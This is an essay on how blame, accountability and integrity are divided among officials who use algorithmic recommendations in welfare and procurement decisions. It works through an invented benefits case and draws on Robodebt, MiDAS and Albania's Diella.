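Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *The Responsibilities of Agents*, distinguish senses of responsibility using the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's story of a captain who gets drunk and wrecks a ship. The captain was responsible by *role* for keeping the ship safe, and the drinking was a *cause* of the wreck. Whether the captain deserves *blame* is a separate question, since someone who drank because of severe clinical anxiety might have caused the wreck without being able to help it. Rubel and colleagues add that a morally responsible person owes others an *explanation* of what they did and why.

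The four usually go together, but not always. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that a manager may take the blame for an employee's decision. Someone may also be unable to explain a decision properly because they relied on an opaque system, and still deserve blame for relying on it.

In an invented case, a cleaner receives a benefit for people who live alone. Her brother stayed with her over the winter and moved out in March, but his bank still has her address. In June, software compares the records and wrongly flags a second adult in the flat. The screen reads "Undeclared adult. Stop payment", and a caseworker presses "Accept". The cleaner goes eleven weeks without the benefit and falls behind with her rent. The official who hears her appeal finds the brother's new tenancy agreement, which the cleaner had uploaded in April, and restores the benefit.

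Four people besides the caseworker had a part in this. The developer, who works for an outside company, wrote the rule for matching addresses and warned the agency that about one flag in five would be wrong, mostly because people move without updating their records. The agency head read the warning but bought the system anyway and had it recommend stopping payments at once, assuming caseworkers would catch the errors. The manager never saw the warning and expects each caseworker to clear 50 flags a day, which leaves about eight minutes for a check that takes 25 to do properly. The manager also questions anyone who rejects more flags than their colleagues do. The legislator sponsored the law that lets the agency stop a benefit before hearing from the claimant.

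| | Cause | Role | Blame | Explanation owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | Accepted the flag | Deciding this claim correctly | Little | What they looked at before accepting |
| Manager | Set the pace of work | Making sure that staff can do the checks | Some | Why staff had eight minutes |
| Agency head | Chose the system and its advice | Running the agency fairly and lawfully | Most | Why the agency stops payments first, despite the warning |
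| Developer | Wrote the matching rule | Supplying a product that works as described | Little, because of the warning | How the rule produces false flags |
| Legislator | Sponsored the law | Making laws that treat claimants fairly | Depends on what they knew about errors | Why claimants get no hearing first |

All five caused the outcome, in the sense that the cleaner would probably have kept her benefit if any one of them had acted differently. Causes of this kind are not shares of a fixed total, so the manager's contribution does not make the caseworker's any smaller. The entries under blame are judgements that a reader may reject, and the theories below disagree mainly about them. The agency owes the cleaner eleven weeks of benefit payments regardless of who is to blame.

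### Many hands

It is hard to hold any one official morally responsible for a government decision because so many officials contribute to it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. People usually respond by holding either the person at the top or the whole organisation responsible. Thompson argues that both responses distort the idea of responsibility, and that it is better to ask whether each person helped to cause the outcome and whether they acted knowingly and freely.

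Blaming whoever is at the top happens to give a reasonable answer in the cleaner's case. But if the manager had received the developer's warning and hidden it, blaming only the agency head would let the manager off. If the agency as a whole takes the blame, the cleaner may get an apology from "the department", but none of the five people will have much reason to behave differently.

Thompson's approach also helps in judging excuses. The caseworker might say that anybody else at that desk would have accepted the flag. This is a poor excuse, because every caseworker could use it, and then nobody would seem to have stopped any benefits. "Nobody told me that one flag in five is wrong" is a much better excuse, since the caseworker had no easy way to find out. The agency head can't use that excuse, having read the warning.

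The drawback is that somebody has to establish who knew what, and agencies may have little interest in keeping the evidence. It can still be done, as Australia's public service showed when it investigated individual officials over Robodebt.

### When nobody could have predicted the error

The problem of many hands arises because too many people are involved, whereas *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that with some machines nobody can be held responsible. People are responsible only for what they know about and can control. We hold the operator responsible for what a machine does if it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer if it is faulty. This arrangement fails when a machine keeps learning during use, because neither of them can predict its behaviour. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive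 stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer might be able to prove that the system would improve over time, but could not have foreseen that particular delay.

The software that flagged the cleaner does not learn in use. It follows a fixed rule with a known error rate, so Matthias's argument doesn't apply to it. If the agency replaced it with a system that retrained itself every night on the caseworkers' latest decisions, nobody could say in advance whom it would flag. But the agency head could still monitor roughly how many flags were wrong. Someone who stops benefits for 10,000 people, knowing that about 2,000 of them are entitled to the money, cannot use as an excuse that nobody could predict which 2,000. Matthias thinks such statistics do not help to settle who is responsible. That may be true of one delay in one lift, but it is hard to accept as a defence for an agency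 that applies a system to thousands of people.

Matthias briefly considers having an expert check every result and take responsibility for it, but sets the idea aside in a footnote because a machine such as an automatic lung cancer detector is meant for places where no expert is available. The benefit agency did have someone to check the flags. If that person could not catch the errors, the reason was the agency's staffing and had little to do with machine learning.

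Rubel and colleagues reply to Matthias that focusing on the machine's behaviour is too narrow. People also tested the system, sold it, bought it and switched it on, and they can answer for those choices even if they could not predict what it would do next. On this view, there need not be a responsibility gap as long as someone can account for the decision to use the system. They leave open whether any genuine gaps remain, but warn that a company or agency can claim there is one to avoid questions about its own conduct.

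This is a good reply, but it does more to show that someone owes an explanation than that someone is to blame. An agency head who had tested a system carefully, published the results and given staff time to check the flags might not deserve any blame for a freak error, but would still have to explain why the agency had used the system.

### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on the wrong person when an automated system fails. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame despite having had only limited control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest operator protects the technology and the people who designed and manage it.

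One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers attributed the accident to human error. But it began with a clogged pipe that had been causing trouble for weeks, and the plant's managers had chosen not to shut down the reactor to deal with it.

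Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that they got far more blame than their control over the plant justified. The cleaner's caseworker would be in the same position if the agency disciplined them but kept the target of 50 flags and the advice to stop payments immediately. Green examined 41 laws, policies and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms, and argues that such rules encourage this outcome by letting agencies and suppliers pass accountability down to junior staff, who mostly cannot do the checking the rules expect.

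Blame does not always fall on the most junior person. After the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands, the government resigned. Power plant accidents are also sudden and public, with an identifiable person at the controls, whereas a wrongly stopped benefit may go unnoticed outside the claimant's home. Perhaps it is more common in welfare offices for nobody to take any blame. The idea of a crumple zone can also be overused. It would not apply to a caseworker who had read the tenancy agreement and accepted the flag anyway, because they would have had all the control they needed.

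### Agency laundering

People at the top can avoid blame without anybody below them taking it. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a university department chair who wants to abolish a subject but doesn't want to anger the people who teach it. The chair appoints a committee, knowing that its members want to abolish the subject too. When the teachers protest, the chair says that it was the committee's decision. Rubel and colleagues call this *agency laundering*, by analogy with mixing dirty money into the takings of an honest business. Someone launders their agency when five conditions hold:

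1. They are morally responsible for some area, such as stopping benefits.
2. They give something else, such as a committee or a computer system, a part in causing what happens there.
3. They present it as having qualities that matter morally, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. By doing so they obscure how far they caused the outcome themselves.
5. As a result, they fail to give a proper account of it.

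The fifth condition distinguishes laundering from ordinary delegation. A chair who appointed the same committee because they really believed in democratic government would only have to explain the appointment, and could do so truthfully.

The benefit agency meets the first two conditions, and whether it meets the rest depends largely on what the agency head tells people. If the head says, "Our system detected an undeclared adult, and a trained official confirmed it," that obscures the head's own decision to stop payments before asking questions. It also hides that decision behind the caseworker as well as the software. Rubel and colleagues point out that a person in the process can be used for laundering just as well as software can. If the head instead says, "We knew that a fifth of the flags would be wrong, and we decided that the savings were worth it," the agency is not laundering anything,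 although many people would think the decision indefensible.

Rubel and colleagues apply the test to public schools in Houston, Texas, which dismissed teachers partly because of scores from a system called EVAAS. The school district defended the system by saying that it reliably measured pupils' progress. Even if it did, that would not show how much a teacher contributed to the progress, and the American Statistical Association noted in 2014 that most studies find teachers have only a small effect on test scores. Teachers who asked why they had lost their jobs therefore got a misleading answer. This example is more convincing than a simple refusal to explain would be, because the district gave a true statement about the system instead of a reason for the dismissals.

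The case of an agency head who sincerely believes that caseworkers catch the errors is less clear. Rubel and colleagues say their definition seems to allow for accidental laundering, but they leave open how much it matters morally. The cleaner has just as much trouble getting an honest account whether or not the head is sincere. A head who has never checked how many flags caseworkers reject is careless, but that is not as bad as setting out to deceive.

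### Whose decision was it?

All of these accounts concern something that went wrong. Zeiser argues that there can be a problem even when the recommendation is right, because the decision may not express the value judgements of the person who signs it. Philosophers call this connection between a decision and a person's values *attributability*. Zeiser's example is a recruiter, Susan, who values team spirit and good work habits but is wary of workaholics. If she follows software that ranks applicants by criteria she doesn't understand, she makes the appointment, but it no longer expresses her values. This is true even if the criteria happen to match her values, because she never had the chance to endorse them.

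The recommendation to stop the cleaner's benefit also rests on a value judgement that paying someone who is not entitled is worse than leaving someone who is entitled without money for weeks. If the caseworker would otherwise have phoned the cleaner first, the decision followed from the agency's priorities and the caseworker only signed it.

Zeiser considers three remedies. Users could learn what values the system contains and decide whether they endorse them, they could adjust the system to match their own values, or the system could provide information without a recommendation. Providing only information helps, but it doesn't remove the problem entirely, because somebody still chose which records count as evidence of a second adult and how much evidence is enough. Zeiser therefore suggests that attributability is a matter of degree.

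Adjusting the system to each user may suit doctors, but it would be a bad idea in a benefits office, because the cleaner's income would then depend on whether her caseworker was strict or lenient. Public officials are supposed to apply the law's priorities even where their own differ, so Zeiser's idea needs some modification here. It seems enough that the caseworker understands the priorities behind a recommendation and can defend them as ones the law allows. That standard is still demanding, and pressing "Accept" on an unexplained flag doesn't meet it.

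### Danaher's case for letting go

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that we should sometimes welcome a gap in responsibility, whereas most people in this debate want to find someone to hold responsible. His argument is about *tragic choices*, in which moral obligations conflict and a person who meets one must fail another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients will wrong one of them, or at least feel that they have. People can pretend that such a choice isn't tragic, make it and live with the guilt, or hand it to someone else. Handing it to another person only moves the distress. Danaher's example is social media moderators, who look at horrific posts so that other users don't have to. A machine feels no distress, so delegating the choice to it causes less distress overall, provided that nobody then insists on tracing the blame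 back to a human.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that people who delegate a decision are as responsible for it as if they had made it themselves. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they are still responsible for the result. Danaher replies that choosing to delegate is a different act from making the tragic choice, and can be blameless even if the result is painful. Two farmers who ask an arbitrator to divide a field, for example, do so in order not to have to settle the matter themselves. Danaher also doubts that anyone should take the blame for a truly tragic choice. If no one should, delegation loses nothing of value.

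Danaher limits the argument to tragic choices and reliable machines, and says people should debate openly whether to delegate. If they delegate too much, they may lose the ability to make moral choices. Where a system does unexpected harm, Danaher suggests that a public insurance fund could compensate the victims without anyone having to prove fault.

None of this excuses what happened to the cleaner. She was entitled to her benefit, so there was a right answer, and someone with 25 minutes could have found it. The argument fits better where a housing office has ten flats and 40 families in equal need. Using a published formula or a lottery to choose between them could spare an official many sleepless nights, and the belief that officials ought to suffer over such choices would be a poor reason to refuse.

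The families who got nothing would still want to know why, and it is hard to accept Danaher's view that such systems may sometimes be opaque when a public agency runs them. An official's distress can also be useful if it makes them press for more flats. Danaher's case is therefore a better reason not to blame officials than to stop explaining decisions.

### Disputes about facts and disputes about values

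Better information would settle some of these disagreements. An investigator with access to the files could find out how often the flags are wrong, how long a check takes and whether the agency head read the warning. Whether anyone could have predicted a system's errors is also largely a question of fact. So is much of the dispute over crumple zones, which depends on how much control the operator had.

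Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts of the case. People can agree on how much control the caseworker had and still disagree about how much is enough for blame, or about whether a serious harm always calls for someone to blame. Danaher describes Daniel Tigard's view that if no human or machine is a fitting target for blame, nothing is missing and the demand for a culprit was a mistake. Someone who thinks victims are owed a culprit will see a responsibility gap in the same case. Oimann and Tollon argue in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* that the debate largely continues older disputes about responsibility, especially about the importance of reactions such as resentment. If they are right, research on software will not settle the debate.

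### When it is fair to blame the caseworker

Whichever theory one prefers, it seems unfair to put the full blame on a front-line official unless four conditions hold. One is that the official knew the system's limits, or could have learned them with reasonable effort. The cleaner's caseworker could not have known that a fifth of the flags were false. A caseworker who had skipped a training session that covered this would have a much weaker excuse.

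The official must also have had enough time for the check the case required. Eight minutes was not enough here, though it might be for confirming a date of birth. An agency that wants to blame its staff should be able to show that they could properly check all their files within a working day.

Third, the official needs authority to depart from the recommendation. The caseworker had this authority, at least formally, because they could reject a flag. They would have had it more fully if they could also have kept the payments going while they phoned the cleaner.

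Finally, the official must not face a penalty for departing from the recommendation. The risk of losing a job excuses a good deal, but the prospect of an awkward conversation with the manager excuses very little. If the caseworker had seen the tenancy agreement but stopped the money to avoid that conversation, they would deserve serious blame.

Rubel and colleagues, drawing on work by Ben Wagner, hold that people who lack the time or training to decide well cannot be morally liable for the result. That seems too absolute. A caseworker who has too little time to check files can usually still report the problem, and one who says nothing for years while people wrongly lose their benefits shares some of the blame for that silence.

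The same conditions apply to people higher in the agency. The manager did not know the error rate but could have asked for it, and may or may not have had the authority to lower the target. The agency head had the warning, months to act on it and the power to change the system's advice, so most of the blame belongs to the agency head. In another case, people at every level might fail to meet the conditions, and then perhaps nobody would deserve blame. The agency would still owe the cleaner her money and an honest explanation of why the money had stopped.

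## What treating advice as the decision does to an official's integrity

The caseworker who stopped the cleaner's benefit broke no rule and probably deserves little blame. But something seems wrong with signing an order one cannot explain, even when every flag is correct. Whether doing so damages the caseworker's integrity depends on what integrity is, and writers on public office use the word in at least three ways.

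### Bribes, convictions and reasons

The most familiar view is that officials have integrity if they keep to the rules and refuse bribes. Auditors and prosecutors can check this. The caseworker easily meets this standard, having taken no money, favoured nobody and followed the procedure.

The philosopher Bernard Williams used "integrity" in a more personal sense. In a 1973 essay he argued against utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best overall results. He described George, an unemployed chemist who strongly opposes chemical weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the job and do the work faster, so utilitarians seem bound to tell him to accept. Williams objected that this treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to add up, when they are what make his actions his own. A caseworker who believes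 in phoning people before stopping their money faces a milder version of George's choice, since a colleague would press "Accept" anyway. By pressing it, the caseworker gives up some integrity in Williams's sense.

That is a real loss, but the public must want more from officials than personal conviction. A caseworker who sincerely believes that single mothers cheat would also be acting on a deep commitment by refusing to pay them.

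The political philosophers Emanuela Ceva and Maria Paola Ferretti base their idea of office accountability on how institutions work. A job centre functions only if its managers, advisers and receptionists all use their powers for their intended purposes, because nobody can do their own part properly if the others don't. Officials therefore owe one another, as well as the courts and the public, a justification for how they use their powers. Ceva and Ferretti regard a use of power that nobody could justify in this way as corrupt, even if it breaks no rule.

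Ceva and María Carolina Jiménez give the example of a job centre officer who has to contact candidates for a post as an interpreter. The officer contacts a qualified acquaintance who owes the officer money, so that the acquaintance can repay it. The officer takes no bribe and perhaps breaks no rule. But the officer could not give colleagues the real reason, and the officer's manager could not explain the choice in a report.

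The cleaner's caseworker also fails this test, though less discreditably than the officer at the job centre, who had a reason that the office does not allow. The caseworker had no reason beyond the software's advice. If the manager asks why the payment stopped, the caseworker can only repeat that advice, and the manager then has nothing better to tell the cleaner.

Office accountability doesn't seem to require officials to explain everything they sign. A judge can't explain the chemistry of a DNA test, but it seems enough that the judge can say what the test is supposed to show, who inspects the laboratories and how often they make mistakes, and can listen to an expert who disputes the result. The caseworker couldn't say any of this about the flag, because nobody had told them that one flag in five was wrong.

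### Opacity and disengagement

Ceva and Jiménez argue that automation can weaken office accountability, partly because models can be opaque. Officials can account for a decision only if they can access and understand the considerations behind it. A model may be too complex for anyone to trace, its supplier may have a legal right to keep it secret, or staff may lack the training to understand it.

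The main example is MiDAS, a system that Michigan's unemployment agency used to detect fraud. Previously, officers had interviewed claimants before deciding whether they had committed fraud. Between 2013 and 2015, MiDAS wrongly flagged more than 34,000 people, and investigations found that about 90 percent of its fraud determinations were inaccurate. It misread some scanned documents, and it treated discrepancies between a claimant's answers and other records as fraud, without allowing for honest mistakes. The officers in charge had trouble finding the errors, and at hearings some agency staff could not produce evidence for the accusations. Explanations of the system's outputs would have helped only partly, because an explanation can accurately describe how a system used a wrong number.

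Officials may also become less engaged with how their institution works. When software takes over the difficult judgements, they have fewer occasions to question their own work or a colleague's. They may conclude that the institution doesn't trust them, and so care less about it. Programmers and executives at outside companies settle questions that officials used to argue about, such as how many false accusations to accept in order to catch one more fraud.

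The argument from opacity is strong, because people can't give reasons they can't find out. The argument about engagement is a prediction about how people will behave, and there is less evidence for it. Allegheny County's call screeners knew very little about how their score worked, but they kept checking it against what they had heard on the phone. Disengagement is therefore not inevitable, although those screeners could talk to callers and colleagues about a case, which many benefits clerks can't do.

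### What the work does to the worker

The political theorist Bernardo Zacka worked for eight months as a receptionist at an American anti-poverty agency. In *When the State Meets the Street* (2017), he argues that front-line work tends to push people into one of three narrow ways of seeing clients. Some become indifferent and just process cases, some become caregivers who attend to each person's needs, and some become enforcers who watch for cheats. Each attitude responds to something important, so a good official would feel some pull toward all three, and the danger is losing the ability to move between them. With the cleaner's file, an indifferent official would press "Accept" and open the next one, an enforcer would look for more discrepancies, and a caregiver would ring her and might believe whatever she said.

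Zacka's fieldwork was not about algorithms, but they could add to these pressures. The words "Undeclared adult" present the cleaner as a suspect before the caseworker has read anything else, and a target of 50 flags a day encourages indifference. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, too, officials who knew only that a family had scored high had strong reason to act as enforcers.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor explains why such changes might last. *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire practical wisdom through practice, much as they learn a craft. An official learns to notice when a rule doesn't fit a case by dealing with many cases and finding out what happened. If machines take over that work, experienced staff may lose the skill and new staff may never acquire it. That is a problem for any agency that relies on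 its staff to catch the machine's mistakes, which takes the same skill.

Vallor also thinks that technology can improve moral skills. Whether it improves or weakens them in a public office probably depends on which cases staff still decide themselves. If software pays 700 simple claims in every 1,000 and leaves staff more time for the other 300, they will get more practice at hard cases than before. If it also recommends answers in the hard cases, they will mostly practise accepting its recommendations. No study seems to have followed officials for long enough to find out.

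### The case for less discretion

These worries may sound complacent to anyone who has had to bribe a clerk for a licence. The discretion that lets a conscientious caseworker phone the cleaner also lets a corrupt one demand money to restore her benefit. Even honest officials may decide the same claim differently. Discretion can benefit people with money or connections, while poor claimants have the least to offer and the most to lose. Nobody can bribe an online form, and it leaves a record that an auditor can read. Office accountability also favours digital systems here, because an official can justify an automatic payment under a published rule to colleagues much more easily than a hidden favour to a cousin.

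*Govtech against corruption* (Santiso, 2022), from the Development Bank of Latin America, reviews the evidence for this view. One comparison of 127 countries found that electronic government was associated with less corruption, and that its effect was larger than that of bureaucratic professionalism or law enforcement. In Kenya, paying taxes online and by mobile phone reduced meetings between taxpayers and tax officers, and so reduced opportunities for bribery. In Rwanda, bribery in land administration, long known for corruption, fell after digital reforms began in 2008.

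Santiso admits that nobody has settled whether digitalisation causes the reduction, and calls the evidence on its impact "still embryonic and largely anecdotal". Countries that put their services online may be making other reforms too. Kenya, for example, introduced its tax platform together with an integrity programme. A causal link is still plausible, because a clerk who never meets an applicant has fewer chances to ask for a bribe.

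This evidence is mostly about petty bribery, so it measures whether officials keep to the rules, not whether they act on their convictions or can explain a refusal. An agency could eliminate bribery at the counter and still refuse people for reasons that none of its staff could give. In a country where most people have to pay a bribe for a permit, that might still be a big improvement, and it would be wrong to tolerate bribery just to give officials more practice at moral judgement.

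Digital systems may concentrate corruption as well as reduce it. Suppose ten clerks each handle 1,000 licences a year and one takes bribes. That clerk can affect 1,000 applicants. If software replaces all ten clerks, the bribes at the counter stop, but a corrupt person who controls the software can affect 10,000 applicants.

### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would rid public tenders of corruption. Diella had begun as a chatbot that January, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The title has had little legal effect. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* quotes a decree of 19 September that makes Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual ministry.

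Ceva (2026), in *Should an AI Minister Fight Corruption?*, objects to the promise even if the software works. Buying things for the state takes judgement, because officials must interpret the criteria for bidders and weigh competing aims. If a system makes the choice and nobody can turn its workings into reasons officials would give as their own, the officials can say that "the computer decided". Ceva regards this as deflecting responsibility, much like the agency laundering Rubel and colleagues describe. She would have Diella act "as a sentinel, not as an adjudicator". It could flag unusual bids and compare offers, while named officials made the awards and answered for them.

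Diella does not yet seem to do either job. Besmir Semanaj, an IT expert, told DW that there was no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker. In November 2026, Rama said the government was ready to start building its new electronic procurement system, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of maximum budgets and the evaluation of bids, but people will still make the decisions. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn 2027, the agency reported in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. Diella presented the new procurement model in a video in mid-November, and the press still called Diella the "virtual minister", according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve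 të Përqendruara*.

This is formally close to the role Ceva recommends, but it may not be in practice, because whoever writes the specifications for a tender can often determine the winner.

Prosecutors are investigating AKSHI, the state agency that developed Diella. They accuse its senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks, according to IntelliNews. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported in September that the investigation had overshadowed Diella's first anniversary. The accusations are unproven and concern the officials, not Diella's outputs. But the government would rely on an agency like this one to keep the new system free of corruption.

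Rama also says that tenders without competition fell from 31 percent of procedures in 2012 to 2.4 percent last year. If that is right, Albania's procurement improved a lot before Diella had any part in it. Like Santiso's evidence, however, the figure measures whether officials followed a procedure, and people can still rig a tender even when several firms enter it.

### How Robodebt created debts

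Australia's Robodebt scheme is a better test of these ideas about integrity, because several official inquiries have examined what individual officials knew and did. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to *Part A* of the Australian Public Service Commission's findings. The Department of Human Services compared the earnings that people on benefits had reported with annual figures from the tax office, and sent debt notices where the two did not match. The New Daily (2023) reports that the scheme wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people.

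The error was in the arithmetic. Suppose a woman earns 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year, at 2,000 dollars a fortnight. She then loses her job and spends the remaining 13 fortnights on benefits. She earns nothing in that time and truthfully reports it. The tax office's record shows 26,000 dollars for the year, and the scheme spread this evenly over all 26 fortnights:

26,000 / 26 = 1,000 dollars a fortnight

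The department's records now appear to show that she earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight in which she told the department she had earned nothing. In a simplified version of the benefit rules, she gets 550 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above 150. With no income she was entitled to the full 550. With an income of 1,000 she would have been entitled to

550 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = 125 dollars

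Under the scheme, the department would therefore calculate that it had overpaid her by 425 dollars in each of 13 fortnights, or 5,525 dollars in total, although she owes nothing. A 10 percent penalty would bring the supposed debt to nearly 6,078 dollars.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight and hid it, but someone whose earnings varied can have the same annual total, so the total can't distinguish the two. The social policy scholar Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report on averaging for the Royal Commission into the scheme, explains in The Conversation that people without standard full-time jobs are unlikely to have stable earnings. Averaging is especially unreliable for students because the academic year does not match the tax year. Many benefit claimants belong to one of these groups.

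In this report's terms, Robodebt made a bad inference about the past, not a prediction. It was also less opaque than a complex model. Officials only needed to know how to divide by 26 to see how it worked, but they could not justify the result.

### What officials knew

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that some officials had seen the problem before the scheme began. In January 2015, an official named Kimber drafted an email warning that the proposal "fundamentally changes the assessment of income" and that neither policy nor legislation supported it. The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* says the warning was later toned down. According to the commission's summary, reproduced in James Cook University's *Justice for Robodebt*, a February 2015 briefing called the Executive Minute acknowledged that officials could not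 rely on averaging to produce accurate results. It also described a plan to apply tax data to 866,857 people, with estimated gross savings of 1.2 billion dollars.

The scheme continued despite the doubts. The tax office wrote to the department in December 2016, raising concerns about the use of its data. Mulgan (2024), in *Ten lessons for public servants from Robodebt*, puts much of the responsibility on the heads of in-house legal divisions, who did not pass on their staff's doubts. He also blames senior leaders who failed to get independent advice while maintaining that the scheme continued a long-standing lawful practice. The scheme had no lawful basis, and the government eventually reduced debts based on averaging to zero, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes.

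Some front-line staff objected to what their managers asked of them. In 2016 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to a supervisor and an internal help desk that staff were expected to "ignore evidence that no debt exists" and to "collude" in raising debts that should not exist. She called this fraud. In 2017 she said that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers", as the minister recalls in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*.

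Taylor's emails are a good example of office accountability. She could not reconcile the debts with the purpose of her job, so she asked her colleagues for a justification. An officer who silently applied the same debts would have followed instructions and taken no bribes, so they might have passed the rule-keeping test, at least until a court examined the rules. That officer would have done much worse if a colleague had asked why a woman with no income owed 5,525 dollars. We can't tell from the emails how many staff shared Taylor's view.

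The Australian Public Service Commission then investigated whether officials had broken the service's code of conduct. In September 2024 it announced that 12 of the 16 people referred to it had done so, 97 times in all. Ten were current or former employees whom it did not name. Their breaches included failing to pass on reasonable concerns that the policy was unlawful, telling staff not to consult people who could have corrected the advice, and setting deadlines without considering what staff could manage. The commission recommended reprimands, fines or demotions for the four who were still in the service, one of whom retired before being penalised.

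The other two, Kathryn Campbell and Renée Leon, had each run the Department of Human Services. The commission found that Campbell failed to ensure the department got legal advice in 2017, and restarted averaging that August when she knew or should have known that the debts might be wrong. It also found that she created and allowed a culture that kept people from properly considering problems with the scheme. According to SBS's *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*, the inquiry reported that staff felt unable to raise risks. The commission found that Leon misrepresented the legal position when she told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that it was "not uncertain". She was also slow to tell her minister about the Solicitor-General's advice on whether the scheme was lawful, and slow to stop averaging.

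The code requires officials to behave honestly and with integrity. The commission found that Leon had breached this requirement, but all 12 of Campbell's breaches were failures to act with care and diligence or to uphold the service's values. The code therefore treats integrity mainly as honesty. On Ceva and Ferretti's view, a culture that stops staff from raising problems is a failure of integrity even if nobody lies, because it prevents officials from asking one another for reasons.

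The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) applied an even narrower test. Its *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* of 11 March 2026 covers six people whom the Royal Commission had referred to it. The NACC found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officers of the Department of Social Services in 2015, while they were preparing the proposal for a cabinet committee, and that Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC did not refer either of them to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence. Key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal trial.

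The NACC found no corrupt conduct by the other four, whom Information Age names as Campbell, Catherine Halbert, Annette Musolino and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister. Its finding on Campbell is consistent with the earlier finding that she breached the code 12 times, because the NACC examined specific events and applied a different legal test. But the two inquiries point to different conclusions about whether her conduct showed integrity.

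### What the software did and what managers chose

Robodebt produced false debts because managers chose to treat an annual figure as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Despite the scheme's name, staff could make this error without the later online system. The first version was manual, and clerks with calculators would have got the same wrong answers more slowly.

Managers also changed what happened after the calculation. Compliance officers had previously contacted people, examined their files and asked employers for information before deciding whether there was a debt. Under Robodebt, according to the Royal Commission's account reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, tax data became the main evidence, even if neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed it, and people had to disprove the figure or owe the money. Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC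 rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, says that the NACC's report supports his evidence that averaging was a long-standing practice. Averaging was in use before Robodebt, but an officer who rings the employer after averaging someone's income is much less likely to raise a false debt than one who simply sends a bill.

| Feature of the scheme | Software or managers? |
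|---|---|
| Spreading annual income over every fortnight | Managers chose the method |
| Making people disprove the debt | Managers chose this too |
| Raising debts in very large numbers | Managers wanted the savings, and software made the volume possible |
| No allowance for unusual cases | Software applied fixed rules that people had written |
| Continuing after warnings | Managers |

The software did make things worse. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Royal Commission's description of it as "extremely rigid", with no ability to depart from its set rules. A clerk who saw that a woman's job had ended in December might have stopped to ask about it, but the software could not. By taking over the examination of each file, it also removed many of officials' chances to notice something wrong, which is what Ceva and Jiménez mean by disengagement.

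But Taylor and the lawyers who had doubts were still engaged, and it made little difference. Robodebt supports the view that institutions depend on officials being able to ask for reasons and get them. It gives much less support to the claim that automation prevents this, because managers ignored the questions when they could have answered them.

### How little anyone has measured

None of this evidence measures how algorithms affect officials' integrity. Research on digital government mostly concerns bribery. Studies of overrides show how often officials depart from advice, but not whether they could defend the decisions they signed. The code of conduct inquiry came closer because it examined people's reasons in detail. However, it covered only the 16 people referred to it and had no comparison group of officials who had worked without the scheme.

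A more direct test would not be hard to design. Researchers could pick decisions at random from before and after an agency introduced a system, and ask the officials who signed them to explain their reasons without looking at any recommendation. Colleagues who did not know which decisions had involved the software could then judge whether the reasons fitted the law and the case file. The earlier decisions would be essential for comparison, because officials may be no better at explaining decisions they made alone.

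## Practices meant to keep the decision with the official

Governments usually try to keep decisions with officials through policies that require a human to oversee the algorithm. Green argues that officials cannot do the checking these policies require, and that the promise of checking makes flawed systems look safe enough to use. Agencies could take more specific measures instead, but researchers have tested few of them in real offices.

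### Green's two objections and his alternative

Of the 41 documents Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made solely by a machine and 14 stress that officials may depart from its advice. The other seven call for meaningful human involvement but, according to Green, don't define it. Agencies often adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were.

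Green illustrates the second failure with a case in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the officers, and the department disciplined a detective and a commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system should answer for the arrest. Better checking also would not satisfy someone who thinks the police should not scan faces at all, and it might even make the system harder to oppose.

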